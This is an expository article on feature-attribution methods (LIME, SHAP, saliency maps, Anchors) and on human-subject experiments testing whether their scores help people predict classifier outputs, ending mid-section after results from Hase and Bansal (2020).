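# Human simulation studies of feature-attribution explanations such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

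## Feature scores and the test of predicting a model

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for its contribution to that output. A feature may be a word in a text, a column in a table or a region of an image. If a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) rejects a loan application, the attribution might give existing debts a large negative score and salary a small positive one. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and the saliency map, which lays the scores over an image as a heat map. All three appeared between 2013 and 2017, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still count feature attribution among the main ways people encounter complex predictive models.

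These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns a single output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs. Combining local explanations does not necessarily produce a global one, because a feature that matters a lot for one loan applicant may hardly matter for the next.

A fairly modest test of feature scores is whether they help a person predict what the model will do. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tested whether feature scores make models more simulatable, using material such as income records, reviews and photographs. The gains were mostly small, and what the scores measure may help explain why.

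A small model with invented numbers can illustrate most of the methods. It predicts the probability that a person has a high income from whether they have a degree and whether they work long hours. When neither fact is known, the probability is 0.3. A degree alone leaves it at 0.3, long hours alone raise it to 0.4, and the two together raise it to 0.9. The two facts interact, because a degree adds nothing by itself but adds 0.5 for someone who works long hours. The prediction to be explained is for a person who has a degree and works long hours.

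### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a classifier using only its outputs. LIME first represents the input as a set of on/off switches, one for each word in a text or each patch of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random switches turned off, which removes those words or greys out those patches, and records the classifier's output for each copy.

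Copies that resemble the original count for more than copies that have lost most of their content. The weight of a copy $z$ is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away. Finally LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that reproduces the classifier $f$ on these weighted copies. In the general form, the explanation is

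$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the row of switches for the copy $z$. The first term is the weighted squared error of the simple model, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice $g$ is a linear model with at most $K$ features. An exact search for the best $K$ features would take too long, so the program picks $K$ features with Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then fits their weights by ordinary least squares, and these weights are the scores that people see.

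The case in the tiny income model has only four possible copies. If the full case gets a weight of 1, each copy with one fact missing gets ½, and the copy with neither gets ¼, the best linear fit starts at 0.08 and adds 0.33 for the degree and 0.43 for long hours. The total is 0.84, but the model's output is 0.9, and LIME does not require the two to match.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this approach has limits. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out patches of the image will not reveal that. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it well. The explanation then lacks faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the output depends on.

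### SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the joint winnings of a group among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his formula to a model's features. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

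$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over all orderings of the features.

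With two features, there are two orders. If the degree comes first, the output stays at 0.3, a change of 0. If it comes second, after long hours, the output rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a change of 0.5. The degree's average change is 0.25. Long hours add 0.1 when they come first and 0.6 when they come second, an average of 0.35.

Adding these to the starting point gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.9, which is the model's output. The scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output (the one with no features known), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others. The second property is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. The third is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not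 fall.

The uniqueness holds only once someone has defined what "known" and "unknown" mean. Most models cannot run with missing values, so SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values. Programs commonly approximate this by filling the gaps with values from other records, as though the features were independent. This can create unrealistic records, such as a nine-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's outputs for them go into the scores.

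The scores also depend on the starting point. If the person in the example is compared with somebody who already has a degree, long hours get the whole remaining difference of 0.6 and the degree gets nothing. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both results are valid, since each is based on a different comparison.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also becomes impractical as features are added, because each new feature doubles the number of feature sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples the feature sets instead. It runs the same sort of weighted regression as LIME, with weights that make the answer converge on the Shapley values.

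### Saliency maps

The plain gradient is the oldest of the common methods for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how steeply the score for a class changes as each pixel changes, and plotted the size of that slope. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the slopes for all pixels at once.

The trouble with slopes is that they describe only the spot where the input happens to sit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At an input on the flat stretch the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it produced the entire rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$, and accumulates the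 slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores, like Shapley values, sum to the output minus the baseline output.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output to the pixels. Each artificial neuron divides its share of the output among the neurons that fed it, for instance in proportion to what each supplied, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

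Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed Grad-CAM, which computes its scores at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. For the networks in the paper, the result was a map of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched over the whole photograph. The map's values do not sum to the network's output.

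The simplest method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's top answer to "tennis ball".

The methods can disagree considerably about the same output. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Experimental results on one method's usefulness are therefore weak evidence about another's.

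### What a reader can and cannot work out from the scores

In the example of the person with a degree and long hours, a reader who sees the Shapley values will naturally assume that removing a fact would lower the probability by that fact's value. Without the degree, the reader would expect the probability to fall by 0.25, to 0.65, but the model gives 0.4. If the model predicts a high income at 0.5 or above, the reader expects that prediction to stay the same when it actually changes.

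The table shows the same exercise for the LIME fit above and for occlusion. Occlusion scores each fact by how much the output drops when only that fact is removed (0.5 for the degree, 0.6 for long hours).

| Case | Model's output | Expected from Shapley values | Expected from the LIME fit | Expected from occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Degree removed | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
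| Long hours removed | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Both removed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.2 |

Every column contains an error. Shapley values give the right prediction when neither or both facts are removed, but not when only one is. Occlusion is right about single removals by construction, but predicts a negative probability when both facts are removed. LIME is closer than Shapley values on single removals because its weights favour close copies, but its prediction is still on the wrong side of 0.5 when only the degree is removed. No pair of additive scores could fill a column correctly, because the scores would have to be 0.5 and 0.6 and also add up to 0.6. When features interact, one score per feature cannot fully describe how the model behaves.

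It is an empirical question how much this matters for real classifiers, with dozens of features and milder interactions, and whether people do the subtraction at all.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought the best evidence comes from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. But such experiments are slow and expensive, so they also proposed simpler tasks for ordinary participants, two of which became the standard tests of simulatability.

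In forward simulation a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then has to deal with a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to make the change themselves: what would have to be different for the model to reach some other output? For the income model, a participant might have to say what would bring the person in the example below 0.5. (Losing either fact would do it.)

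Later tests reversed this. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a controlled comparison that included LIME on income records and film reviews. They edited the inputs themselves and asked participants to predict the outputs, arguing that collecting creative answers from people does not scale. That version has remained in use, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation in the same way. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, use a narrower version, in which the only question is whether the output rises when one named feature rises.

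Participants who must find an edit themselves have to pick out the feature that matters from all the others. If they instead judge someone else's edit and there are only two classes, they will be right half the time by guessing. The advantage of the judging task is that answers are easy to mark and different groups can answer identical questions.

The counterfactual test seems closer than the other to what feature scores are supposed to provide, because the scores are about one input and its question is about a similar one. It is also the test on which the example above fails.

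### What a sound test needs

If participants see LIME scores and then predict a classifier's outputs correctly 75% of the time, that accuracy is almost meaningless on its own.

People can learn a lot about a model from examples of what it does, and they also use common sense, so they might have reached 74% without any scores. A study therefore needs a no-explanation baseline, which is the accuracy of people who see the same examples and outputs without explanations. (This is unrelated to the baseline input of integrated gradients.) The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two accuracies. Experimenters can measure it in the same people, before and after they see explanations, or in separate groups. Testing the same people cancels out differences in ability, but practice can also change their accuracy. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

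An explanation can also leak the output that the person is supposed to predict. Shapley values leak it completely when the display includes the baseline output, because the participant can add up the numbers shown, such as 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35, without knowing how the model works. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's display has the same problem, since it includes a predicted probability. For such methods, forward simulation in its original form, which shows participants an explanation of the same input they are predicting, requires only addition. Removing the totals would help only partly, because the output is still easy to guess when nearly all the coloured words in a text favour one class.

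The common fix is to show participants explanations for some inputs and test them on others. This works, but it makes the task much harder, because participants must draw a general lesson from a few local explanations and apply it to inputs that come with no explanation. A poor result could mean that the scores held little information about the model, that participants could not generalise from them, or that participants forgot them. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original input and the question concerns the edited one.

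Where separation is impossible, statistics can do part of the job. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied explanations in written English, which often restate the answer outright. They sort the items by whether an observer can name the output from the explanation alone. Within each group they take the observer's accuracy with input and explanation, subtract the accuracy with the input only, and then average the two groups with equal weight:

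$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \mathrm{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Weighting the two groups equally matters because the leaking group is usually much larger. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and about 97% in another. Leakage spoils the test, but they rightly don't count it against the explanations, since a good explanation of a decision will usually reveal what the decision was.

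The last requirement is to balance the test items by correctness, so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Without this balance, if a classifier is right on 85% of its inputs, a participant who always recognises the correct label can ignore the model, give that label every time and still predict the model's output with 85% accuracy. Highlighted words might also help people recognise the correct label more quickly, for example by drawing the eye to the one damning adjective in a review, and the resulting improvement would be mistaken for a better understanding of the model. On balanced items, a participant who always gives the correct label scores only 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

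Counterfactual tests also need a balance between edits that change the model's output and edits that don't. If most edits leave the output unchanged, participants can score well by always answering "same as before", so Hase and Bansal chose edits that had an even chance of changing it.

A balanced set contains far more of the model's mistakes than people would meet in ordinary use, so accuracy on it is not an estimate of how well they would predict the model in practice. This hardly matters when comparing people with and without explanations.

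### Prediction, truth, trust and liking

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier for which predicting the model's output is very different from predicting the true label. It sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person who reads the messages for their meaning would agree with this classifier most of the time without knowing how it worked. A person who has seen the scores could predict that it might well label a devout message containing "Posting" as atheist. A balanced simulation test can detect this kind of success, which raw agreement with the model would mostly miss.

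The same classifier shows that prediction and trust are different, since someone who understands it well enough to predict it should trust it less. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to use it, and much of the early evidence for feature attribution concerns such decisions. In the human studies in the Grad-CAM paper, for example, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps helped people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave identical predictions. This is useful, but a person can sense which of two networks relies on more sensible parts of a picture and still be unable to say what either will do with the next picture.

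Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of tasks also includes a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. This is even further from testing whether people can predict the model, and they may favor explanations that agree with their own reasoning. Hase, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers B to a question whose true answer is A. An explanation that supports A resembles what a human would write but does not help people understand why the model chose B. Ratings do not seem to be a safe substitute for testing either, since Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings of explanations were associated with correct predictions.

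Accurate knowledge about a model may not be enough to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) studied saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. They found that the maps helped participants learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

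## Early tests with LIME, Anchors rules and highlighted words

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested LIME on people, two years after introducing it, against a newer method of their own. The new method, also called Anchors, explains an output with an if-then rule instead of a set of weights. If a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule might be that sentences containing both "not" and "bad" get a positive label. Anchors is not a feature-attribution method, because its rules give no scores, but it is a useful comparison because they designed it to fix what they saw as LIME's main fault.

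### Where a weight applies

That fault is that readers cannot tell which other sentences a LIME explanation applies to. In the sentence about the film, LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which is accurate for that sentence and close variants of it. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will get the wrong answer. The display leaves out the distances that LIME uses to weight its copies, and people could hardly calculate them in their heads. Readers also have to add and subtract the word weights.

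An Anchors rule carries its own limits. A rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ counts as an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z|A)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(z) = f(x)\}\big] \geq \tau$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the $z$ are altered copies of $x$ that still satisfy the rule. With $\tau$ at 0.95, as in the paper, the classifier must give the same output for at least 95% of those copies. The program builds rules one condition at a time, and among those that pass it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. Where the rule does not apply, the reader knows that it is no help.

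Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and Anchors on simulated users before testing them on people. One simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every new record, however different, and predicted the classifier's output correctly 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and the classifier. Simulated users of Anchors rules were right 93% to almost 100% of the time, but only on the records that met the rule. A third simulated user relied on LIME only when its weights implied a probability above a threshold. When the threshold was set so that LIME was as precise as Anchors, neither method consistently covered more records. LIME's weights therefore held a good deal of usable information, but the threshold that achieved this varied from 67% to 91%, and finding it required looking at the test answers.

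### Twenty-six students

The human experiment used measures from an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model, and precision is how often they are right when they try. This differs from the coverage of a rule, which is the share of inputs that meet the rule's conditions. The third measure was effort, which the experiment recorded as time.

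The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They worked with a classifier of income records and another that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. For each classifier, they first browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten random unseen records. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and Anchors explanations for the other. The students also worked with a model that answers questions about images. For each of two images, they predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations, choosing from five possible answers.

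Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives their results and adds a column of correct answers, calculated as precision times coverage, which is roughly the share of all items that the students predicted correctly.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Correct, of all items (%) | Seconds per prediction |
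|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 44 | 29.8 |
| | 1 LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 61 | 28.5 |
| | 1 Anchors | 100.0 | 43.1 | 43 | 13.0 |
| | 2 LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 71 | 37.8 |
| | 2 Anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 54 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 53 | 35.7 |
| | 1 LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 54 | 24.6 |
| | 1 Anchors | 97.8 | 24.6 | 24 | 14.4 |
| | 2 LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 46 | 24.4 |
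| | 2 Anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 43 | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 24 | 18.7 |
| | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 41 | 8.6 |
| | Anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 21 | 13.9 |
| | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 41 | 11.1 |
| | Anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 27 | 3.7 |

Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that Anchors was better than LIME, and it clearly was on precision and speed. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors. Two thought they would be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with Anchors.

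Compared with no explanation, LIME's results are mixed, but better than the comparison with Anchors suggests. On income, precision rose from 55% to 68% after one explanation and to 90% after two. On re-arrest, it rose from 83% to 98% after one and fell to 73% after two, which is hard to explain except as noise or confusion over how to combine two sets of weights. On the first picture, LIME mainly led people to answer far more questions. They gave more correct answers, but wrong answers also doubled, from about 15% of all questions to about 30%.

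Some of these gains may come from practice, since the round without explanations always came first. The groups were also small. If half the students saw each combination, as the design implies, the 98% precision for one Anchors rule on re-arrest comes from about 32 answers.

### What optional answers reward

In all six comparisons in the table, people with LIME predicted more items correctly than people with Anchors. Anchors users had higher precision because they mostly declined to answer, and precision is calculated only on the items they answered.

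Declining to answer can be right, and people are better off knowing the limits of their knowledge. But precision on its own favours narrow rules. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the income classifier puts just above the line, with a probability of 0.57. The Anchors rule for him has nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and schooling. A student who saw it could be perfectly precise by answering only for men almost identical to him, and still know almost nothing about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may explain such cases better.

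High precision with Anchors is also nearly guaranteed, because the program accepts only rules that hold about 95% of the time. Anyone who applies a rule correctly and otherwise abstains will be right about that often. The experiment showed that students can follow an if-then rule and notice when it doesn't apply, but not that they understood the model.

If the students had flipped a coin whenever they chose "I don't know", their accuracy on re-arrest would have been about 71% with no explanation, 62% after one Anchors rule and 71% after two, compared with 77% after one LIME explanation and 64% after two. On income, Anchors would have led after one explanation (72% to 66%) and LIME after two (81% to 73%). Real guesses would probably be more accurate than coin flips, so these figures do not estimate the results of a compulsory test, but they show that the ranking depends on how missing answers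 are treated. Hase and Bansal later made every answer compulsory for this reason. *MaNtLE* (2023), which introduces a rival method that explains classifiers in English sentences, followed their procedure on income records and found little advantage for LIME or Anchors. Predictions improved in 15% of cases with LIME and 19% with Anchors, and got worse in 38% and 31%, respectively.

Another weakness is that Ribeiro and colleagues drew the test records at random, without balancing those the classifier got right against those it got wrong. One of their rules for the income classifier is that married Americans who work more than 45 hours a week earn over $50,000. This rule describes the classifier's predictions, but it would also help a student who was only guessing people's real incomes.

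### Highlighted words

The problem of true labels is worse with text, because anyone can tell from a film review whether the critic liked it. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, partly addressed this by choosing documents according to whether the classifier had been right. The documents were film reviews, classed as positive or negative, and newsgroup messages, classed as Christianity or atheism. Nguyen trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each set, but showed people only the network, which was 83% accurate on reviews and 94% on messages.

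Crowd workers saw a document with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's output. They were told that the network could be wrong. The words came from LIME with 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the document, from omission (occlusion applied to single words), or from saliency (the plain gradient for each word). Another group saw random words highlighted. Five workers judged each item, and 851 worker accounts gave 15,300 judgements across the two datasets.

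| Highlighted words | Accuracy, film reviews (%) | Accuracy, newsgroup messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 61.6 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1 | 76.1 |
| Omission | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Saliency | 85.1 | 79.0 |

These effects are large, and workers could not have produced them just by guessing the true label. The network was right on 62% of the reviews in the test and 69% of the messages, so a worker who always gave the true label would have predicted its output only that often. The gains were largest where the network had made a mistake. When it had wrongly classified a positive review as negative, workers shown ten random words guessed its output correctly only 36% of the time, because they judged the review itself. Workers shown ten words from LIME's larger sample guessed correctly 75% of the time.

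However, leakage can explain these results. The highlighted words came from the document in question, and the methods had picked them because they supported the network's output. Nguyen's screening questions, which workers had to pass, even included reviews with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted, as examples where the answer was obvious. No group saw the text without highlights. Random highlights are an odd substitute for plain text because they may mislead people who have learned to trust highlights, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real ones.

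Nguyen then replaced some of the ten saliency words in the film reviews with random ones. Accuracy fell from about 86% with none replaced to about 65% with eight replaced. Workers were evidently using the words, but they would also do so if the words only revealed the model's answer.

Some highlights misled the workers. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with good reviews, presumably because of the directors. When these words were highlighted in a negative review that the network had called positive, most workers guessed wrong. The network also classified a message from the atheism group as Christian because of words such as "thanks", "question" and "seminary". The workers read the message, saw that it came from an atheist and guessed atheism. In both cases the highlights fairly represented what the network had used, but people could not tell which class the words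 supported. Highlights do well on this test when their ordinary meaning matches the model's use of them, but people most need an explanation when the two differ.

Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with two automatic measures of faithfulness. The first is the share of words that a program must delete, most important first, before the output changes. The other is the average fall in probability as the top words disappear:

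$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the document without its top $k$ words, $K$ is 10, and the angle brackets mean an average over documents. Nguyen calls the correlations with human accuracy moderate, but they are weaker than that, and automatic word deletion is a poor substitute for testing human readers. For film reviews, the correlations between the second measure and human accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the network had been right and which class it had chosen. For one group of correctly classified messages, the correlation was negative, at −0.16.

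### Guessing from the words alone

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, took this design further by hiding the document. They treat explanation as communication in which one party sends a few words from the text and the other tries to recover the classifier's output from them. Two people judged 200 film reviews from shuffled clouds of words. Their answers matched the classifier's 89% of the time with five words chosen by erasure, which is close to Nguyen's omission, and 74% of the time with five words chosen by gradients.

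A program that Treviso and Martins trained to choose words did best. They trained it together with a simple machine reader, and the pair was rewarded when the reader recovered the classifier's output from the chosen words. People shown these words, fewer than three per review on average, matched the classifier on 97% of the reviews. For a long, favourable review of a documentary, the program picked out "great" and "excellent".

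A program trained to explain a classifier by sending words to a machine reader could, in the extreme, send "good" for every positive output and "bad" for every negative one. Those words would convey the output perfectly but leave out almost everything about how the classifier reached it. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins barred very common words and mostly hid the classifier's output from the program during training. When they let the program see the output every time, the machine reader's success rate rose to 99.9% and the variety of words fell sharply. They concluded that the success rate does not capture the quality of an explanation.

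In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained program seemed to choose words that signaled the classifier's output to the machine reader in a way people often missed. The machine reader recovered the output from those words 94% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time.

Balancing correct and incorrect predictions does not prevent leakage either. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, had people guess the class of a text from three fragments, and the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Scores ranged from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). On Amazon reviews, LIME's words scored 0.69 and random words 0.06, so LIME conveyed the classifier's answer well. In another task with Amazon reviews, people saw the highlights for two classifiers, one of them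 poorly trained, and had to say which was more reasonable. LIME scored −0.02 on this task and random words 0.02, so LIME's highlights did not help people identify the better classifier.

### The case for keeping the explanation in view

The visible design is still useful. It is forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first defined it, and it resembles ordinary use in one important way. A loan officer who consults feature scores has them beside the application and does not have to remember last week's scores and apply them to a new applicant. Failure with the scores in view is also strong evidence against them. When Nguyen's workers misread "quentin", they had the review and the highlights in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain the error.

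Success is harder to interpret, because the loan officer sees the output too and has to decide whether to accept it, not guess it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals and a simulated system that judged whether their fat content exceeded a certain level. The system's explanations were either similar meals or lists of recognised ingredients, not feature scores. People who had to predict the system's answer from the explanation trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who saw the answer and had to make their own decision trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but caught more of the system's errors when they saw the similar meals.

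## LIME on income records and film reviews

Ribeiro and colleagues let their students skip items, and Nguyen's workers saw highlights in the same text whose class they had to guess. In 2020 Hase and Bansal avoided both problems by requiring an answer to every question and keeping the explained inputs apart from the test inputs. They also measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations, and balanced the items by whether the model was correct. They tried ten combinations of explanation method and data, and found a clear gain only for LIME on income records. On sentences from film reviews, LIME made almost no difference.

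The experiment is too small to establish that people can learn how a model treats a dozen columns but not how it treats thousands of words, though that may be true.

### Participants and classifiers

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked in person, on spreadsheets, after a short lesson and a quiz on the task and their explanation method. Hase and Bansal excluded two people who did badly on the quiz and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten people took a second test with different data and a different method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

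One classifier, a small neural network, predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The records came from Adult, a public dataset with columns such as age, occupation and marital status. The other classifier labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On unseen data, the income classifier was right 83% of the time and the review classifier 81%. On the balanced test items, both were right half the time.

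Besides LIME and Anchors, the experiment included three methods that Hase and Bansal built or adapted. Prototype shows the most similar example from the training data, Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips, and Composite shows the other four explanations together. In each test, a participant saw one method and one kind of data.

### The two tests

The forward simulation test had four phases:

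1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

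The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw 32 inputs (or 16, if time was short), each with its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version. They predicted the classifier's output for the edited version. In the second round, they got the same inputs and edits, plus explanations of the original outputs.

A program made the edits by generating 10,000 random variations of each input and picking one with the required output, so that half the edits changed the classifier's output and half did not. In an income record, it gave one to three columns new random values. In a review, it replaced a few words, usually no more than five, with words that appear in similar contexts. Many of the edited reviews were unnatural sentences, but Hase and Bansal kept them because a classifier has to produce an output for such inputs too, and they wanted to test all of its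 behaviour.

Everyone who worked with the same kind of data got the same items, so no method could benefit from an easier set. But this also made each extra participant less informative.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the before-and-after comparison to the explanations that language models write of their own answers.

### What the LIME display contained

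For each explained input, participants saw five features with their LIME weights, followed by a baseline, the sum of the weights and a total. Hase and Bansal give the example of a review that calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review was favourable, but the classifier labelled it negative.

| Line in the display | Value |
|---|---|
| look | 0.15 |
| best | 0.10 |
| teenagers | −0.08 |
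| they | −0.12 |
| cynical | −0.18 |
| Baseline evidence | 0.54 |
| Sum of weights | −0.13 |
| Total evidence | 0.41 |

The baseline is the starting point of LIME's linear model, and the total, 0.41, is LIME's estimate of the probability that the classifier gives to "positive". This is below 0.5, which is consistent with the classifier's negative output.

In the counterfactual test, the edit changed "cynical" to "crass" and "serious" to "deliberate". Removing the weight of "cynical" raises the total to 0.59, which would make the review positive. But "crass" is about as negative a word, and if its weight is the same, the total stays at 0.41. The display shows no weight for "crass" or "serious", so participants had to combine LIME's weights with their own guess about how the classifier would treat a new word.

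### Changes in accuracy

The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with the 95% margin. The columns for income records and film reviews each combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests each combine both kinds of data, so the two pairs of columns group the same responses differently.

| Method | Income records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
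|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
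| *Average accuracy before explanations (%)* | 70.74 | 62.67 | 69.71 | 63.13 |

With LIME, participants' accuracy rose from about 71% to 82% on income records (p = .014) and by one point on film reviews (p = .834). When Hase and Bansal grouped the responses by test, LIME's gains of 5.70 points in the forward test (p = .197) and 5.25 in the counterfactual test (p = .309) were not statistically significant. Besides LIME's gain on income records, the only significant result was Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test (p = .032).

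Participants did not reliably predict the review classifier's outputs. In a talk about the experiment, Hase and Bansal reported that the best average accuracy on reviews after explanations was 66.47%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

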